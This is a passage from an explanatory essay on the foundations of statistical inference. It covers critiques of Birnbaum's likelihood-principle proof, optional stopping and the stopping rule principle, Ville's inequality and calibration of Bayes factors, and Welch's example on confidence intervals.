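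P-values illustrate the difficulty for frequentists. Testing whether the coin was fair gave p-values of 0.073 under the twelve-flip plan and 0.033 under the three-tail plan, so their average in the mixture with the die is 0.053.

| Outcome of the mixture | Averaged p-value | P-value for the plan used |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-flip plan, 9 heads and 3 tails | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Three-tail plan, 9 heads and 3 tails | 0.053 | 0.033 |

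A statistician who reports the averaged p-value obeys sufficiency but violates conditionality. One who reports the p-value for the plan used obeys weak conditionality but reports different p-values for two outcomes with the same value of T.

### Restricting the premises

Early critics accepted the logic of the proof but narrowed its principles. In 1970 James Durbin proposed that statisticians should condition on an ancillary statistic only if it is a function of the minimal sufficient statistic, the most condensed summary that is still sufficient. This blocks step 3. After 9 heads and 3 tails, T does not include the plan, so the plan is not a function of T and his rule forbids conditioning on it. The rule still allows conditioning on the instrument in Cox's example, because the two instruments give likelihood functions of different widths and the minimal sufficient statistic therefore shows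 which instrument was used.

Durbin's restriction has an awkward consequence if a researcher really did roll a die to choose between the two coin plans. It would stop them from conditioning on the plan they know they followed, merely because an outcome of one plan matches an outcome of the other.

In 1975, John Kalbfleisch distinguished experimental ancillaries, such as an actual die roll, from mathematical ancillaries, which arise only from the form of the model. On his account, we condition on the experiment actually run before we apply sufficiency, so no mixture remains in which to merge the two outcomes.

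Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, accepts that such restrictions are logically sound but says that the approach "reeks of adhockery". He adds that some unwelcome consequences may still follow from the weaker premises, including the claim that stopping rules are irrelevant.

### Evans on chains of equivalence

In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Evans (2013) objects to how the proof links its steps. He treats each principle as a set of pairs of results that count as equivalent. Neither set contains the pair made up of the first and last results in Birnbaum's chain. That pair follows only if we also accept every equivalence obtained by chaining pairs together.

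Chaining related pairs together can make a relation meaningless. Suppose two whole numbers are related if they share a factor greater than 1. Then 2 is related to 6, and 6 is related to 3, but 2 and 3 share no such factor. If we also count numbers as related whenever a chain connects them, every number above 1 is related to every other, and the relation no longer distinguishes between them. Evans therefore thinks the theorem needs an extra premise, that we accept all the equivalences generated by chaining, and he sees no good reason for frequentists to grant it.

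Evans also shows that, once we allow chains, conditioning on ancillary statistics is enough to connect any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods, without using sufficiency. He traces this to the known problem that one experiment can have several conflicting ancillary statistics. In his example, θ is either 1 or 2, and the outcome is a cell in a two-by-two table.

| True θ | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
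|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Row 1 has probability 1/3 and column 1 has probability 1/2 under both values of θ, so the row and the column are each ancillary. Suppose we observe row 1, column 1, which favours θ = 1 by 2 to 1. A frequentist could assess the reliability of this estimate by conditioning on the row, in which case the better-supported value of θ is the true one with probability 1/2 if θ is 1, and 3/4 if θ is 2. Conditioning on the column instead gives 1/3 and 5/6. The strong conditionality principle makes both analyses equivalent to the original experiment, and therefore to each other, although their error rates differ.

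Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum assumed the extra premise from the start. He wrote Ev as a function, which assigns one conclusion to each combination of experiment and outcome. So if A and B lead to the same conclusion, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. Peña and Berger also note that the two-way table does not affect Birnbaum's actual premises, because the weak conditionality principle covers only mixtures in which a random process picks an experiment, and neither the row nor the column is such a process. With the weak principle, the proof still requires sufficiency.

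Their reply seems right about the 1962 theorem. But they agree with Evans that the table is a problem for frequentists who want to condition more widely. They know of no restricted rule that specifies which ancillary to use in every problem.

### Gandenberger's new proof

Gandenberger designed a proof that avoids the restrictions of Durbin and Kalbfleisch. It keeps conditionality for real mixtures and replaces sufficiency with a premise about splitting an experiment into two stages. For example, a spinner might have two red regions and two blue ones, where we know that the red regions cover half of the area but do not know the size of each region. We could spin it once, or we could toss a fair coin and then spin a smaller spinner that has only the red regions or only the blue ones, in the same proportions as before. Every region has the same probability under both procedures, so Gandenberger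 thinks that knowing which procedure produced a result could not help us estimate the sizes.

The proof adds artificial outcomes to an experiment so that the enlarged experiment can be split in two ways. One split leads back to the original experiment, and the other leads to a simple experiment with two outcomes. Any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods lead to the same simple experiment, so they are equivalent. Both splits use an explicit coin toss, so Kalbfleisch's restriction does not block the proof.

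Gandenberger says that the intuition about the spinner still holds when an experiment can be split in two ways. Frequentists have reason to disagree. Evans's table is in effect a spinner with four regions that we can split by row or by column, and the error rates depend on which split we choose. Someone who thinks that error rates are part of the evidence will accept either split on its own but not both together.

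### Mayo's objection and Dawid's answer

Mayo argues that a frequentist can accept sufficiency and weak conditionality and still reject the likelihood principle. She reads conditionality as an instruction to use the sampling distribution of the experiment that produced the data, if we know which one it was, rather than the sampling distribution of the mixture.

On this reading, the proof fails between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about the mixture, where both outcomes have a p-value of 0.053. In step 3, we discard the mixture and report 0.073 or 0.033. Going from step 2 to step 3 requires treating 0.053 as equal to both 0.073 and 0.033, which Cox's advice was meant to deny. Mayo concludes that the proof either contradicts itself or assumes that the plan makes no difference.

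Dawid answers that Mayo has changed the premise. Birnbaum's conditionality principle requires the conclusions from the mixture and the component experiment to match, but it does not tell us to replace one with the other. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and Mayo's instruction, but says that this has nothing to do with Birnbaum's theorem. Mayo also objects that Birnbaum's statistic T reports the result of an experiment that nobody ran, since her version of it relabels a three-tail result as a twelve-flip one. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), another response to her paper, points out that any label for the merged outcome will do.

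Peña and Berger locate the change elsewhere. They separate a method's output, such as a p-value calculated for the mixture, from the conclusion a person draws. In their reading, Mayo applies sufficiency to the output and conditionality to the conclusion. The output for the mixture is 0.053 after both outcomes, so her version of sufficiency holds even though the person concludes 0.073 after one and 0.033 after the other. If both principles apply to the conclusion, as in Birnbaum's paper, the proof works.

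Martin and Liu (2014), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference, Revisited*, agree with Mayo that she has refuted Birnbaum, and say that the likelihood principle no longer constrains frequentists. They do not think this supports frequentism, because they think valid inference needs more than a sampling model. They agree with Mayo because they think her version of conditionality is the correct one, but they do not discuss whether it was Birnbaum's.

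Dawid is right about the theorem, but Mayo has described a position that a frequentist can hold. A frequentist who always reports the p-value for the plan used gives the same report whether or not a die chose the plan, so they satisfy weak conditionality even as an equality. They give up sufficiency as a rule about final conclusions in mixtures. To defend this, they have to explain why the plan matters even though, given 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability of each plan does not depend on θ. They answer that the plan determines the error rates, which will satisfy only someone who already thinks that error rates are part of the evidence.

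### The computer-checked version

In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (September 2026), Lincovil Curivil and Patriota proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their version covers experiments with finitely many outcomes and finitely many possible values of θ. They define a procedure as any rule that assigns an output, such as an estimate, a p-value or a posterior probability, to each combination of experiment and outcome. They prove that a procedure respects the likelihood principle if and only if it respects the strong form of conditionality, which covers every ancillary statistic.

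The proof uses conditionality four times to connect any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods. In the coin example, we can cap the three-tail plan at a thousand flips to make it finite without changing the probability of 9 heads and 3 tails. We write q for 44 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

A larger experiment can run the twelve-flip plan with probability 1/10 and otherwise give one of two dummy outcomes, u and v. Outcome u has probability (1−q)/2, where q = 44θ⁹(1−θ)³ and θ is the probability of heads, and v has the remaining probability. The event that the plan runs is ancillary because its probability is 1/10 for every θ, and conditioning on it gives back the twelve-flip plan. The event that the result is either 9 heads or u is also ancillary. Its probability is 1/2 for every θ, because 9 heads has probability (1/10) × 220θ⁹(1−θ)³ = q/2 in the larger experiment. Conditioning on this event leaves two outcomes,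 9 heads with probability q and u with probability 1−q.

The same construction works for the three-tail plan if it is run with probability 2/5. The result of 9 heads and 3 tails again contributes q/2, so the second kind of conditioning leads to the same two-outcome experiment. The chain runs from the twelve-flip plan to its larger experiment, then to the two-outcome experiment, then to the other larger experiment, and finally to the three-tail plan.

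A frequentist would object well before the end of this chain, which equates results with p-values of 0.073, 0.011 and 0.033. The second is the p-value for a fair coin after 9 heads in the two-outcome experiment, 44/4096.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota also prove that sufficiency is a weaker requirement whenever θ has at least two possible values. The p-value based on the likelihood ratio respects their form of sufficiency, which compares outcomes through the sampling distribution of the minimal sufficient statistic, but it does not respect conditionality. In their example, one experiment has an outcome with probability 0.1 under the null hypothesis and 0.2 under the alternative, and another has an outcome with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values are 0.1 and 0.2. Conditionality is therefore the only one of Birnbaum's premises that rules out this p-value.

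These results settle the mathematics for finite models, but statisticians still dispute whether to represent evidence by a single function Ev, with equality for "equivalent evidence". If we use such a function, chaining is automatic because equality is transitive. Sture Holm and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen instead favoured an ordering, in which conditioning improves the evidence rather than leaving it the same. Moving from the mixture to the experiment actually performed would then improve the evidence, and the chain would fail because it also needs a move in the opposite direction. This is close to Mayo's reading of conditionality. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave the development of an ordering to future work.

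### Vos's critique of the principle itself

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, sets the proof aside and asks whether the strong likelihood principle makes sense. Vos defines the likelihood as a function on a family of probability distributions and treats θ as a label for the members of the family. The twelve-flip plan and the three-tail plan have different families, so their likelihood functions have different domains and cannot be proportional. Only outcomes of the same experiment can have proportional likelihoods under this definition, so the strong principle reduces to the weak one, which frequentists already accept. Vos compares the strong principle to a law that treats fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars as equal because both amounts are "fifty dollars".

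The families differ in ways that matter to frequentists. Vos uses the standardized score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood divided by its standard deviation over repetitions. For a fair coin after 9 heads and 3 tails, the slope is 12 under both plans. The standard deviation is 6.9 under the twelve-flip plan and 4.9 under the three-tail plan, so the standardized scores are 1.73 and 2.45, respectively.

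The analogy with currencies is weaker than it looks, because the two people in the coin example are asking about the same coin. Its chance of landing heads is one physical quantity, and Berger and Wolpert require the parameter to be the same quantity in both experiments before the likelihood principle applies. Vos's definition also does not stop Birnbaum's proof at step 2, because both outcomes belong to a single family in the mixture, so even the weak principle makes them equivalent. Vos would have to object to step 3, which uses the conditionality principle to move from the mixture's family to that of one plan, but Vos does not examine that principle.

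Vos makes the source of the disagreement clearer. He suggests renaming the strong likelihood principle the "parameter principle", because its supporters believe a shared parameter is enough to make two results comparable, and its opponents deny this.

### Birnbaum's change of mind

Birnbaum came to reject the likelihood principle. In 1969, in a passage that Mayo quotes, he wrote that likelihood does not allow "useful appraisal, and thereby possible control, of probabilities of erroneous interpretations". In 1975 he blamed his own premise, writing that an "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". In the end he accepted the principle only when θ has two possible values, both specified in advance. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) notes that his final paper, from 1977, proposed a definition of statistical evidence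 for frequentists.

Gandenberger accepts the likelihood principle as an account of evidence, but treats frequentist principles as reasons for using methods that do not always follow the evidence. Using the likelihood principle to argue against frequentist methods also requires the premise that methods must always draw the same conclusions from equivalent evidence, which he questions in *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*.

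Gandenberger questions that premise, although it sounds obvious. He thinks that a rule about methods is justified only if following it helps us to achieve our aims, and he doubts that following this one always does. When physicists searched for the Higgs boson, they had no reasonable basis for choosing a prior probability that it existed at a given energy, so he thinks that a frequentist test was the right tool, despite its shortcomings. Rewriting sufficiency and conditionality as rules about methods would give a valid proof that nobody should use methods that violate the likelihood principle, but the rewritten rules would need the same justification. The factory with two gauges could reject the rewritten version of conditionality, because following that rule would make the factory miss more of the drifts that it wants to catch.

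## Does it matter why data collection stopped?

When someone flips a coin until the third tail, the results determine when the study ends. Many researchers do something similar but less tidy, looking at the results so far and then deciding whether to collect more. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Under the likelihood principle, it makes no difference to what the data show about θ, but frequentists think it can ruin a study.

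### The stopping rule principle

*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) discusses this consequence as a principle of its own, the stopping rule principle, which holds that the evidence in the data from a finished study does not depend on the rule that ended it.

To see why it follows from the likelihood principle, let x be the full record of a series of coin flips, in order. After each flip, the experimenter stops or continues with a probability that may depend on the flips so far. The probability of the record is then

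P(x) = g_θ(x) × s(x).

The first factor is the product of the probabilities of the individual flips, so for 9 heads and 3 tails it is θ⁹(1−θ)³. The second, s(x), is the product of the probabilities of continuing after each flip before the last and of stopping after the last. Since s(x) does not involve θ, the likelihood function is the same, up to a constant factor, for every such rule. If the rule is deterministic, as in the twelve-flip and three-tail plans, s(x) is 1 for any record on which the study would end.

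Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and L. J. Savage drew the practical conclusion in 1963, in a passage Fletcher quotes. They told researchers, "You may stop when tired, when interrupted by your telephone", or when the money runs out.

The argument fails if s(x) depends on θ. Suppose the person flipping the coin knows whether θ is 0.5 or 0.75, but we don't. They always flip at least twelve times, and then stop with probability 0.9 if the coin is fair and 0.3 if it is not. If they stop after 9 heads and 3 tails, the flips favour 0.75 by a likelihood ratio of 4.8, but the decision to stop favours 0.5 by 3 to 1, so the combined ratio is only 1.6 in favour of 0.75. Under the likelihood principle, we must count the decision to stop here because it is part of the data.

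A stopping rule can also be informative indirectly, by changing a person's prior. Berger and Wolpert imagine a Bayesian who learns that an experimenter intends to keep sampling until the result rules out θ = 0. The Bayesian might suspect that the experimenter has some reason to think θ is exactly 0, and so give that value more prior probability. The stopping rule principle covers only noninformative rules, which affect neither the likelihood nor the prior.

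### What repeated looks do to the error rate

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes a researcher who collects 100 measurements and finds z = 2.1, where z is the sample mean divided by its standard error. The two-sided p-value is 0.036, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the researcher would have collected another 100 measurements and tested again after a non-significant result, both tests need a cutoff of 2.18 instead of 1.96 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The result is then no longer significant, even though the researcher never collected the second batch.

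With the usual cutoff of 1.96 at both looks, the false-alarm rate is about 8%. The first test gives a false alarm in 5% of studies, and the second gives one in another 3%. The total is less than 10% because the second test includes the first batch of data, so the two tests often agree. The rate keeps rising with more looks, and in 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how far it rises for binomial, normal and exponential data. Stuart Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives these rates for comparing two treatments with normally distributed responses.

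| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Simulations in Patra and Jha's *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) agree closely, with false alarms in 19.5% of studies after ten looks at the data and 37.6% after a hundred. A frequentist who knows how many looks there will be can correct for them. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%.

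### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The last row of the table follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value. Suppose θ = 0 and we calculate z after every measurement. Each z on its own has a N(0, 1) distribution, but by the theorem, with probability 1, the sequence keeps returning close to √(2 log log n) as the number of measurements n grows. Because √(2 log log n) grows without limit, z eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed cutoff.

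The square root grows extremely slowly. It reaches 1.96 at about 920 measurements, but it reaches 5 only when n has more than 116,000 digits. Somebody who insists on 1.96 could therefore wait a long time, and in the table 47% of such people are still waiting after a thousand tests. But even people who give up sooner reach 1.96 often enough to matter. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about online experiments, finds severely inflated false-alarm rates at realistic sample sizes.

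The same stopping rule causes the same problem for a Bayesian with a flat prior, one that is uniform over the whole number line. If the measurements have standard deviation 1, the posterior for θ is normal with mean x̄ (the sample mean) and standard deviation 1/√n. The 95% credible interval is x̄ ± 1.96/√n, which excludes 0 exactly when z is beyond ±1.96. An experimenter who samples until the interval excludes 0 will therefore get such an interval with probability 1 even when θ is 0. The coverage at θ = 0 is zero, the worst possible violation of the weak repeated-sampling principle.

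Peter Armitage raised this problem with Savage at a meeting in 1959, warning that anyone who did not know about the stopping rule would be misled. Cox later wrote that the example "is enough to refute the strong likelihood principle". In the blog post *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo quotes both Armitage and Cox. She also quotes Berger and Wolpert, who concede that the experimenter has "honestly" led the Bayesian to see θ as different from 0, but add that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist point of view.

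Bayesians have also used optional stopping as an argument against frequentists. The statistician I. J. Good liked to say that a follower of Fisher can cheat by "pretending he has a plane to catch" and stopping the experiment as soon as the result is significant. Savage objected that the plan to stop exists only in the experimenter's head and so cannot affect what the data mean. Mayo replies that frequentists require researchers to report the overall error rate, and that reporting 5% after repeated testing is cheating. She also denies that stopping rules are only private intentions, because continuing until the result is significant is a different procedure from using a fixed sample size, with different possible outcomes.

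Mayo is right that a frequentist who reports the overall rate isn't cheating. Savage's objection still has force when nobody knows what the experimenter would have done next, as with the second batch of 100 measurements.

### Does a proper prior solve the problem?

Using a proper prior does not remove the problem at θ = 0, although Bayesians often blame the flat prior. They object that the flat prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, so nobody could hold it as a belief. But with a N(0, 1) prior, the 95% credible interval excludes 0 when z is beyond ±1.96√(1 + 1/n). This cutoff shrinks towards 1.96 as n grows, so an experimenter who keeps sampling will still, with probability 1, eventually get an interval that excludes 0.

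Averaged over a proper prior, the interval still contains θ in 95% of studies, whatever the noninformative stopping rule. Its 0% coverage at θ = 0 does not lower this average because a N(0, 1) prior gives that single value zero probability.

Someone who thinks that θ could be exactly 0 should use a different prior. Suppose we give θ = 0 a probability of one half and spread the other half over a N(0, 1) distribution. The Bayes factor for a non-zero θ is then

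exp(nz²/(2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

An experimenter who stops as soon as z reaches 1.96 gives the two Bayesians the following results.

| Measurements when z reaches 1.96 | 95% interval, flat prior | Bayes factor for a non-zero θ | Posterior probability that θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 1.24 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The longer the experimenter has to wait for significance, the more the data favour θ = 0. The second Bayesian avoids being misled only because the prior gave θ = 0 a positive probability from the start. Fletcher points out that a Bayesian who adds this probability after hearing about the stopping rule has treated the rule as informative, so the stopping rule principle no longer applies. Berger and Wolpert's suggestion therefore does not help defend the principle.

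### Calibration under optional stopping

Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is "no problem for Bayesians" because posterior odds mean the same thing however data collection stopped. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeat his simulation in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. It included 20,000 studies with a true mean of 0 and 20,000 whose true means were drawn from a N(0, 1) distribution. Each study stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 measurements. Among studies that ended with odds of, say, 3 to 1 for a non-zero mean, about three times as many came from the second group as from the first.

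This property is called calibration, and Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove it in a few lines in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*. Every possible record on which the study stops with a Bayes factor of exactly c is c times as probable under the alternative hypothesis as under the null, so the total probability of these records is also c times as large under the alternative. The stopping rule affects which records are included, but not the ratio.

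Posterior odds can be calibrated even when false alarms are common. An experimenter who keeps collecting data until the odds favor an effect by 10 to 1 will reach those odds in more null studies than one who looks only once, but also in proportionately more studies of real effects. A reader who sees only the final odds can therefore trust them, provided that real-world effects are distributed like the prior.

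### Ville's inequality

Bayesians also have a reply in frequentist terms. If the null hypothesis is true and simple, meaning that it fixes the probability of every outcome, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k, however long the experimenter continues.

To prove this for the coin, let m₀(x) be the probability of a record x if the coin is fair, and let m₁(x) be the marginal likelihood of x under the alternative. The Bayes factor is then m₁(x)/m₀(x).

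1. List every record on which the Bayes factor reaches k for the first time. For each one, m₁(x) ≥ k m₀(x), so m₀(x) ≤ m₁(x)/k.

2. A single series of flips can produce at most one record on the list, because the Bayes factor can reach k for the first time only once. The probabilities m₁(x) over the list therefore add to at most 1.

3. The probabilities m₀(x) then add to at most 1/k. Their sum is the chance that a fair coin ever produces a Bayes factor of k.

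The proof is the same for a likelihood ratio between two fixed values of θ. The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and on average does not grow when the null hypothesis is true. For the coin, let p be the chance of heads on the next flip under the alternative. The Bayes factor is multiplied by 2p after heads and by 2(1−p) after tails. Heads and tails are equally likely for a fair coin, so the average multiplier is p + (1−p) = 1. E-values, a newer frequentist measure of evidence, are based on the same idea.

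After 9 heads and 3 tails, the Bayes factor was 1.43 in favour of an unknown θ over a fair coin. If the coin is fair, an experimenter who keeps flipping has at most a 14.3% chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 10.

The law of the iterated logarithm does not contradict this, because the value of z needed for a Bayes factor of 10 keeps rising. In the normal example, it is 3.05 after 100 measurements and 3.72 after 10,000. By then √(2 log log n) is only 2.11, and the gap between the two widens as n grows.

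Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved a similar result for posterior probabilities in 1996. In Fletcher's summary, an experimenter who wants to raise the probability of a hypothesis to R times its prior value has at most a 1/R chance of ever doing so. If the hypothesis has prior probability p and is false, the chance is at most (1/R − p)/(1 − p). For example, suppose the experimenter wants to raise the probability of a false hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95. Then R = 1.9, and the chance of success is at most 1 in 19.

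The result assumes that the prior is countably additive, meaning that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, including followers of Bruno de Finetti, allow priors that are only finitely additive, such as a uniform distribution over the whole numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but the total is 1. Foregone conclusions are possible with such priors. The result also doesn't rule out foregone conclusions when the true value has prior probability 0, such as θ = 0 under the N(0, 1) prior.

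### Composite nulls

When the null hypothesis is composite, meaning it allows several values of θ, the Bayes factor averages over a prior within the null. Hendriksen and colleagues show that the 1/k limit then holds only on average over that prior.

The theorem's bound can fail badly at a single value of θ, as the coin example shows. Under a uniform prior, 9 heads and 3 tails gave a Bayes factor of about 21 in favour of θ being above one half rather than below it. Suppose the experimenter's null hypothesis is that θ is at most one half, with a uniform prior from 0 to 0.5, and they keep flipping until this Bayes factor reaches 20. If the coin is exactly fair, they will succeed with probability 1, because the number of heads will eventually rise far enough above half the number of flips. For coins drawn at random from the null hypothesis's prior, they succeed at most 5% of the time, as the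 theorem requires. Nearly all of those coins favour tails clearly enough to make success unlikely.

Hendriksen and colleagues identify an exception in the Bayesian t-test, which tests whether a mean is 0 when the standard deviation σ is unknown. The null includes every possible σ, but if both hypotheses use the prior 1/σ, the 1/k limit holds for every σ, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. A researcher may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because switching from metres to centimetres would change when the study ends.

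Many common problems do not have this structure. In a comparison of men's and women's voting preferences, for example, the null hypothesis is only that the two proportions are equal, and the shared proportion can take any value.

### Default priors

Calibration also depends on the prior, and many Bayesians do not believe the priors they use. The Jeffreys prior for a coin with a fixed number of flips implies that the coin's probability of heads is about ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as to be between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believes this prior should therefore accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and loses 100 cents in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior whether they would take the bet, and most refused.

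They then repeated Rouder's simulation for a t-test but fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed sample size of ten, the reported odds were slightly off. When each study could stop early once the odds reached 10 to 1, the reported odds were on average much too high.

A calculation in Rouder's original setup, where σ is known, shows why. Suppose every real effect is 0.3 standard deviations. If a study reaches a Bayes factor of 10 at the fifth measurement, that result is only 2.6 times as probable with a real effect as without one. At the 25th measurement, the ratio is about 12. The N(0, 1) prior puts much of its probability on large effects, which would show up early. When real effects are small, it therefore gives too much weight to early successes, which are the results that optional stopping selects.

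In another simulation, de Heide and Grünwald compared 100 men with 100 women, using a default prior for tables of counts. Under the null, 50% of each group favoured the Democrats, and under the alternative, 45% of men and 55% of women did. With fixed sample sizes, the reported odds roughly matched the actual odds, but with optional stopping they did not match even roughly.

Some default priors make the question hard even to state. In regression, a popular prior for the effect of a fertilizer depends on the doses the experimenter gives the plants. If the experimenter planned 40 pots and looks at the results after 23, it is unclear whether the prior should use the doses for 23 pots or for all 40.

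De Heide and Grünwald agree that none of this affects a Bayesian who believes the prior, and that default methods can work well when judged as frequentist procedures. Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues simulated researchers who took at least 20 measurements and then stopped when the Bayes factor of a t-test passed 7 in favor of either hypothesis. This procedure missed fewer than 4% of effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and it needed smaller samples on average than a standard t-test. The simulations justify the procedure but not the stopping rule principle.

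### Fletcher's argument from reliability

Fletcher accepts that ordinary priors rule out a foregone conclusion, but argues that a high chance of misleading evidence is still a problem. He thinks that under any measure of evidence, an experiment should not be too likely to support a false hypothesis, and two experiments should not count as equally strong evidence if one is much less reliable than the other.

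His example is a population of flies in which the proportion with white eyes is either 0.5 or 0.6. A researcher catches flies one at a time, stopping as soon as the data favour 0.6, even slightly, or after seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, this researcher ends up favouring 0.6 in 73% of studies, compared with 50% for a researcher who always catches seven flies. Yet if both catch the same seven flies, the stopping rule principle requires them to report the same evidence.

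The 73% depends on a very weak standard of evidence, since a single white-eyed fly is enough to stop. By Ville's inequality, a researcher who waited for a likelihood ratio of 10 would be misled at most 10% of the time, so a Bayesian can meet Fletcher's first demand by insisting on strong evidence. Insisting on strong evidence doesn't meet the second demand, because the two designs still have different error rates. Fletcher wants supporters of the likelihood principle to admit that, in their view, reliability has no bearing on evidence once the data are in. He does not claim to prove that every reasonable version of his demands conflicts with the principle.

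The philosopher Katie Steele suggested that people distrust optional stopping because they imagine a dishonest experimenter. Fletcher answers, following Mayo and Michael Kruse, that a persistent experimenter might equally know that the null hypothesis is false and be trying to convince everyone else. Honest researchers also stop too early because they trust small samples too much.

Berger and Wolpert have a stronger objection, which is that letting the plan affect the estimate increases its average squared error. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an experimenter uses the twelve-flip plan or the three-tail plan, and the flips then give 9 heads and 3 tails, ending with a tail. The standard unbiased estimate of θ is 9/12 = 0.75 under the twelve-flip plan and 9/11 ≈ 0.82 under the three-tail plan. Reporting the midpoint, 0.78, under both plans gives a smaller average squared error whatever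 θ is, because this record has the same probability under both plans and the squared error of the midpoint is always less than the average of the two squared errors.

Fletcher replies that the argument assumes weak conditionality. He rejects that principle because the reliability of the mixture differs from that of either plan. A frequentist who analyses the mixture as a whole can report the same estimate for both plans and avoid the objection.

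Giving up weak conditionality is a serious drawback, because a laboratory with Cox's two instruments would then have to take account of the instrument it did not use. Mayo wants to keep both weak conditionality and the relevance of the stopping rule, so she has to either accept Berger and Wolpert's result or deny that average squared error is the right standard for evidence.

### Sprenger on design and evidence

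Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, tries to end the dispute by separating the design of a study from the interpretation of its data. The stopping rule affects a study's expected cost, size and chance of error, so Bayesians and frequentists should both choose it carefully beforehand. Once the study is over, he argues, the rule doesn't affect what the data show.

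His practical argument is that nobody can check what an experimenter intended. In his example, a new treatment succeeds in 29 of 46 trials. The p-value is 0.052 if the experimenter planned 46 trials, and 0.036 if they planned to stop at the 17th failure. A dishonest experimenter can therefore publish a significant result just by lying about the plan. This lie would not change a Bayes factor. But Bayes factors do not protect readers from an experimenter who samples until the Bayes factor looks good and can then report everything truthfully.

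Publishing the plan in advance would expose the lie, but Sprenger doubts that any plan can cover every reason a study might end, such as a loss of funding or a technical failure. His conclusion that a consistent frequentist would have to throw away data from such studies seems too strong. If the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the results, the sample size is ancillary, so frequentists can condition on it. The difficulty remains when the results may have influenced the decision to stop and nobody recorded how.

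Sprenger also argues that frequentists who take the stopping rule into account are incoherent by their own standards. He holds the observed data fixed and compares two policies. One tests the null hypothesis using the actual stopping rule, so its verdict depends on that rule. The other treats every study as if it had the same rule, so for these data it always accepts the null or always rejects it. Always accepting has the lower expected loss if the null is true, as does always rejecting if it is false. Frequentists would therefore need an opinion about θ to prefer the policy that uses the actual rule, and they try to avoid such opinions.

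The comparison depends on holding the data fixed, which frequentists have no reason to accept. They compare tests over all the data a study could produce. A 5% test that uses the actual stopping rule gives a false alarm in at most 5% of studies, while one that treats the sample size as fixed can give one in every study.

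## What does a long-run guarantee say about the data in hand?

Frequentists judge a test or an interval by how it performs over all the data a study could produce, but a researcher has to interpret one dataset. A procedure that performs well on average can give a result that is known to be wrong, or known to be right, for that dataset. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives a deliberately silly example with two measurements of an unknown mean. The interval is the whole number line if the first measurement is larger, and empty if the second is larger. Each order has probability one half, so the interval contains the mean in 50% of repetitions, as a 50% confidence interval should, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean.

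The 50% is a pre-data assessment, which describes the procedure before anyone has seen the measurements. A post-data assessment describes what the observed measurements show, and in this example it is always 0% or 100%.

### Welch's example

B. L. Welch published a less artificial example in 1939. Two independent measurements come from a uniform distribution between θ − ½ and θ + ½. The interval from the smaller to the larger contains θ when the measurements fall on opposite sides of θ. This happens half the time, so the interval has 50% coverage at every θ.

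Suppose the measurements are 3.0 and 3.1. No measurement can be more than ½ away from θ, so θ must lie between 2.6 and 3.5. The interval between the two measurements covers only a ninth of this range. If the measurements are 2.8 and 3.6 instead, θ must lie between 3.1 and 3.3, so the interval between them certainly contains it.

To find the coverage in such cases, hold θ fixed and look only at repetitions in which the measurements lie a distance r apart. The smaller measurement is then equally likely to be anywhere from θ − ½ to θ + ½ − r, a stretch of length 1 − r. The interval contains θ if the smaller measurement is below θ by no more than r. When r is less than ½, the positions that satisfy this have length r, so the coverage is

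r/(1 − r).

When the measurements are a distance r apart, the interval's coverage is 11% at r = 0.1 and 33% at r = 0.25. When r is ½ or more, the interval contains θ at every possible position of the measurements, so the coverage is 100%. The measurements are less than ½ apart in three quarters of repetitions, and the interval contains θ in one third of those. It always contains θ in the remaining quarter, so the overall coverage is 50%.

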